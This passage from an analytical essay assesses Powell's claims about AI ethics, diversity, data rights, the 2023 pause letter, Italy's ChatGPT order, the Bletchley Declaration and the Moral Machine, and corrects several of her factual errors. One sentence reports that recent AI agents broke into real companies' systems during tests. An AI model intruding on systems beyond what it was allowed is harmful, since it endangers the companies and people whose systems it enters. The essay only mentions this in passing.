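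The bigger difficulty for Powell is that the traders were competitors who did not discuss their decisions. Pacific Standard's *Ethnic Diversity Deflates Market Bubbles*, which gives the locations as Singapore and Kingsville, Texas, attributes the result to a lack of trust, because people are less ready to follow someone from another ethnic group. Distrust is useful in a bubble, where copying others is the mistake, but people who have to build something together also need to rely on one another.

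Mock juries are closer to what she describes. Samuel Sommers found in 2006 that racially mixed juries deliberated longer than all-white ones, discussed more of the facts and made fewer errors about them. This is good support for her claim about deliberation, at least when the task is to weigh evidence.

Her speaking page goes further and says that creative friction increases profitability. The consultancy McKinsey did most to popularise that belief, with four reports between 2015 and 2023 that linked executives' ethnic diversity to higher profits. *McKinsey's Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited* (Green and Hand, 2024) repeated the test on the large American companies in the S&P 500 index. It compared executives' diversity in mid-2020 with company results over the previous five years and found no significant link with profit margins, sales growth, shareholder returns or any other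 measure tested.

Hand and Green also object that McKinsey measured profits first and diversity afterwards, a problem Hand described to Chicago Booth, the business school's magazine. Green suggested that profitable companies have more time and money to spend on diversity. Their own test kept McKinsey's order, so it cannot show whether diverse executives would raise profits later, but it does remove a good reason to believe they would. Powell could drop the promise of profit without weakening her argument much, since a team that prevents harm to customers may be worth having even if it earns the company nothing.

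In the most relevant experiment, reported in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), Bo Cowgill of Columbia and colleagues had about 400 AI engineers write programs to predict people's mathematics scores. Most of the bias came from the training data. Women and minority engineers did not write less biased programs than other engineers. But engineers from the same group tended to make similar errors, and averaging the predictions across groups improved them. Powell is therefore right that a mixed team can help, but a company that has to choose should fix its data first.

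### Whose data, and who gets paid

Powell would extend creative friction to people outside the company. She told CXOTalk that developers should ask a product's intended communities to imagine the best and worst it could do to them, and should then prepare for the whole range. Those communities may see dangers that no engineer would think of. She accepts that this takes more time and often more money.

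She also presents it as a way to obtain data. She calls what people tell the developers "intellectual capital", which the company can reuse elsewhere and sell, and says people who feel included will want to provide it. She thinks this benefits both sides. But she did not say that the company should pay these people or let them veto the product, and without pay or a veto they may be giving away market research. Her third principle, reclaiming data rights for people, ought to make her more suspicious of this.

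Under Sutner's version of that principle, people own their data, so they could sell it themselves. Such a market would at least make companies ask first, and would give people some of the money, though probably not much. Facebook's 2023 revenue was about $45 per monthly user worldwide, before costs, so even a generous share would hardly change anyone's life. People who needed the money would also have the most reason to sell.

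Kleiner told SupplyChainBrain that "we are our data", which is a better argument for rights that nobody can sign away than for a market in personal data. Much of that data also concerns more than one person. Someone who sells their genetic test results is selling information about their siblings too, who may not have agreed to it.

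## Existential risk and present harms in her interviews

Most of the dangers Powell discusses are harms AI already does to particular people. According to the book summary on her home page, in the wrong hands these systems "amplify human bias, enable dangerous frauds, and harm vulnerable people". One of her interviewers noted that the book does not dwell on artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at nearly any intellectual work. Existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, worldwide catastrophe, takes up a few minutes of her hour with CXOTalk. That balance suits her audience, since an executive can have a credit system tested for bias next month but can do very little about extinction.

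She also worries about how readily people confide in these systems. She said that ChatGPT's first users began to feel that it understood them, and that many of her students at New York University were asking their devices whom to date, where to study and what job to take.

### Layoffs, auditors and prompt engineers

Powell offered some encouragement to people afraid of losing their jobs to AI, telling CXOTalk that "so many great jobs" were on the way, including AI auditing and prompt engineering, which involves wording requests to a chatbot. In her next answer, she said company boards were asking how to save money with AI, and she took the real question to be "how do we lay off a bunch of people". She did not say whether the people laid off would get the new jobs, and a call-centre worker, for example, would need a good deal of training to audit an algorithm.

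Her forecast for prompt engineers was wrong. By spring 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* was calling the job obsolete. It cited a Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers in which prompt engineer ranked second to last among the new roles their companies were considering. The models had become better at interpreting what people meant, and writing prompts had become a small part of other jobs.

Auditors have better prospects because the law is starting to require them, as in Illinois from 2028, though that law covers only a handful of developers. There may be more work in routine checking. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues, according to Fortune, that using AI responsibly can add layers of supervision and verification. These jobs may not be great. In an interview with Salon (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow calls a person helped by a machine a "centaur" and a worker driven by one,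 as at Uber and Amazon, a "reverse centaur". Someone who has to approve an AI's output all day at the AI's pace is closer to a reverse centaur.

### "No longer science fiction"

Krigsman, the CXOTalk host, passed on a question from Arsalan Khan, a regular listener, about whether governments should have an office to check that companies follow responsible practices. Powell did not answer directly. She said there was "a whole other conversation", shaped over the years by science fiction, about AI taking over the world or blowing it up. She mentioned an open letter from March 2023 and the Bletchley Park summit that November, then said, "Now, this is a real thing. This is no longer science fiction."

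She may have meant that AI could now destroy the world, or only that governments had begun to treat the possibility as real. She gave no scenario or probability, so the remark is weak evidence of what she expects to happen, but it does show that she doesn't dismiss the danger.

She added that the journalists who cover such risks are often not the ones who cover the chipmaker Nvidia, and that their audiences differ too, so anyone who wants to stay informed has to follow both. She said the short, medium and long term, and military and business uses, are "all very different things". Separating them makes sense when choosing remedies, because a biased hiring system and an AI-designed virus call for different laws. But the technology is harder to separate, because the same model can write marketing copy and find security flaws in a bank's software.

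She also sees an arms race behind the everyday products. She said that an order President Trump signed in his first term aimed to make the United States first in AI by 2025, in response to a Chinese directive with the same date. Trump's 2019 order set no date, and China's 2017 plan aims for world leadership by 2030, with 2025 as an interim milestone. She is right about the rivalry, though, which is one of the main reasons governments are reluctant to slow AI development.

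### The pause letter and CRISPR

Powell recalled the March 2023 letter as a call by thousands of experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and "the famous Elon Musk", for a six-month moratorium on advanced AI models. Her account is close to the text of Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which now has more than 31,000 signatures, not all of them from experts. The letter asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to step in if they refused. Companies could have kept selling and improving their existing systems, and the letter explicitly does not seek a pause on AI development in general.

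Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The letter also called for new regulators, labels on synthetic media and liability for the harm AI causes. Much of this is similar to what Powell proposes in her book. The pause itself was the weak part because, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, the letter called for a "verifiable" moratorium but gave no way to verify it.

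"We didn't pause, we accelerated," Powell told CXOTalk, and she put this down to "our capitalistic human DNA". Musk, for example, announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter appeared.

She contrasted all this with CRISPR and Doudna's call for a worldwide discussion of gene editing. The letter makes the same comparison, citing changes to the human germline (the genes people pass on) as a technology that society has already paused. That pause has mostly held, but in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

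Powell said that with CRISPR "you can't really have one without the other", meaning the cures and the designer babies. But the two can be separated, which is a large part of why the pause worked. In late 2023 British and American regulators approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease that edits a patient's own blood-forming cells. The changes do not pass to the patient's children, so regulators could allow the treatment and still forbid edited embryos. Such a line is much harder to draw for a general-purpose AI model, because the same knowledge of chemistry helps both pharmacists and poisoners. Edited embryos also have hardly any lawful market, while a better AI model earns money from the day it is released.

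### Why Italy blocked ChatGPT

In the same answer Powell said that Italy had paused and ended up banning ChatGPT, as if it had taken the letter's advice. The letter and Italy's order came within days of each other, but Italy had other reasons. On 30 March 2023 the country's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order that temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. A summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *Italy's Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT* (2023), lists as grounds unlawful processing of personal data, the lack of any system to keep children out, and a bug that had shown some users the titles of other people's chats. The authority's press release, which the publisher Otto Schmidt reprinted in English, adds that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people.

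Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) set equally practical conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain to people how it used their data, let them correct or delete false statements about themselves and object to the use of their data for training, and check users' ages. Nothing in the document concerned more powerful models. OpenAI made enough changes for the service to return on 28 April.

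The Italian case illustrates Powell's third principle, reclaiming data rights for people, better than it illustrates a pause for the sake of humanity. A regulator used an existing law to get OpenAI to make changes in a month, while the letter's signatories got no pause.

Powell thought some cities had banned ChatGPT too, and suggested Montreal as an example. Montreal is not known to have done so, though Canada's privacy commissioner opened an investigation in April 2023. New York City blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, but its schools chancellor reversed the decision in May.

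### What governments signed at Bletchley Park

Powell's most serious factual mistake on this subject concerns the Bletchley summit. She said that more than 20 nations, including the United States and China, had signed a promise not to deploy advanced AI that could destroy the world. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) contains no promise to refrain from deploying AI of any kind. She was right about the countries, since 28 of them signed it along with the European Union, including the United States and China.

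The Bletchley Declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or accidental, and is especially concerned with cybersecurity and biotechnology. The governments resolved to study the risks together, develop policies suited to each country, and support a research network. They said that companies building the most powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans. An executive who relied on Powell's account would think that governments had already ruled out the worst systems, when they had only agreed that such systems were a concern.

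A smaller group went a little further on the summit's second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten countries, the EU and several AI companies recognised the importance of working together on testing. China is not among the countries it names.

Companies made a promise like the one Powell described nearly three months after her interview. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. The promise was voluntary, and Powell has explained better than most people why competition may lead companies to break such promises.

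### The Moral Machine

Powell doubts that anyone can build morality into AI, because people do not agree on what is moral. As evidence she cites the Moral Machine, an online experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that also appears in the book's introduction. Joel's notes on Six Pixels of Separation also list the difficulty of aligning AI with human values when cultures and individuals differ.

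The website showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. Visitors chose whether the car stayed on course and killed one group or swerved and killed another. Each session had 13 dilemmas. The researchers varied the number of characters in each group and their age, sex, fitness, social status and species. They also varied whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to save them. By comparing millions of choices, the researchers could estimate how much each factor mattered on its own.

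Powell said the Moral Machine had received 233 million responses. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported about 40 million, from 233 countries and territories. The authors' manuscript puts the number of participants at more than 2.3 million.

She also said that the world did not agree "on any of this stuff", except that most people would save a younger life before an older one. The researchers found strong preferences worldwide for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Participants were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Dividing the participants by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion did not reverse any of the nine preferences studied.

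Powell said that people in France and Italy would rather save the old, for their wisdom. In the paper, however, France had one of the strongest preferences for saving the young. It belongs to the "Southern" group of countries, along with most of Latin America, where this preference was strongest. Italy is in the "Western" group, which also favoured the young. Powell was probably thinking of the "Eastern" group, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* reports that China ranked 115th of 117 countries for sparing the young, and that people in the Eastern group were more likely to save the old. The second claim is also overstated, since the paper says only that the group's preference for the young was much weaker.

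The participants were volunteers who had found a popular website, so they were not typical of their countries. The corrected results still weaken Powell's argument, because countries mostly differed in how strongly they held a preference, and much less often in its direction. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020), by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, found the same pattern with the older runaway trolley problem. On average, 81 percent of people in a country would divert the trolley so that it killed one worker instead of five, but only 51 percent would push a man in front of it to save the five. The percentages varied widely, but people in all 42 countries, including France and Italy, found the push harder to accept.

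### Can people who disagree about a crash agree about a catastrophe?

Even if Powell had been right about France and Italy, it would not follow that people cannot agree on preventing a catastrophe. In the Moral Machine, the brakes have already failed and people must choose who dies. Someone who would save the child and someone who would save the grandmother both want brakes that work. Extinction would kill both the child and the grandmother, so a government would have no such moral dispute to settle. Countries with very different values have also banned biological weapons and phased out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

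People can decide how a self-driving car should act in a crash without agreeing on whom to save. In 2017 a German ethics commission said that a car must never choose between people by age or any other personal feature. The rule goes against the public's preference for saving children, but manufacturers can follow it without anyone having to decide whose life is worth more.

Powell could make a stronger argument. Governments that all want to avoid a catastrophe may still disagree about how likely it is, how much growth to give up and whether their rivals would cheat. A system that talks to a billion people also cannot avoid questions about religion or abortion, on which no answer suits everyone. Whoever trains it has to choose, which raises Powell's question, "ethics for whom?" That is a good reason to distrust a company that claims to have aligned its product with "human values". But much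 alignment research has the more modest aim of making a system do what its operators intend and let them switch it off, which is difficult whatever values they hold. Awad and colleagues were themselves more hopeful than Powell, and wrote that the disagreements they had measured "may not be fatal" to a shared ethics for machines.

### Between two camps

The first work the pause letter cited was "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Its authors criticized the letter. They included the linguist Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team and now runs the research institute DAIR. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that "the harms from so-called AI are real and present" and come from the people and corporations that deploy it. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as labelling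 synthetic media, but thought these were overshadowed by "fearmongering and AI hype", a phrase Fox Business quoted. Their co-author Margaret Mitchell told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority", and listed the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

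The philosopher Nir Eisikovits thought they were exaggerating. In *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb* (2023), he argued that AI performed specific tasks, could not plan the steps towards a large goal and had no independent access to critical infrastructure. This was a fair description of ChatGPT in 2023, but it does not fit newer agents that complete a day's skilled work and have broken into real companies' systems during tests. His fear that people who hand their decisions to algorithms will gradually lose the ability to judge for themselves has lasted better. It is very close to Powell's illusion of control.

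Powell agrees with Gebru and Bender about what companies should work on, and with the signatories that existential risk deserves attention. She has not said that either concern crowds out the other, and some evidence supports her. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran survey experiments on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, and reported in 2025 that reading about existential risk did not make them less concerned about immediate harms. But the two concerns may still compete for legislators' limited time, as the narrow new state laws on AI suggest.

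Another gap in Powell's position is that she says the catastrophic danger is real but offers companies no method for dealing with it. Her calculus of intentional risk covers lawsuits, insurance and reputation, which would matter little after a catastrophe.

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave their talk "The A.I. Dilemma" to a technology audience in San Francisco in March 2023. They opened with the claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from a failure to control AI. The figure came from a 2022 survey in which only 162 people had answered that question, so the claim overstated the evidence. Most of the talk was about more immediate dangers, such as cloned voices, automated hacking and chatbots that befriend children. They argued that a technology that confers power starts a race, and that without coordination the race ends in tragedy.

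This is much like Powell's Apex benchmark, but they drew a different conclusion from it. They wanted the whole industry to slow the public release of large language models, and companies to prove their systems safe before release, as drug makers must. Powell mostly advises one company at a time. Her advice is easier to follow, but by her own account of competition, a company that follows it may lose customers.

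In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei, who had signed the extinction statement, called for a slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one, though he still opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The public campaign has meanwhile moved towards present harms, and the old complaint that existential risk distracts from them is now also made in reverse. Qureshi, introducing a podcast interview, describes safety advocates as split over whether protests about jobs, AI companions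 and data centres draw attention from the biggest risks. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. As outlined, the compact would fall short of the promise Powell thought governments had made at Bletchley Park.
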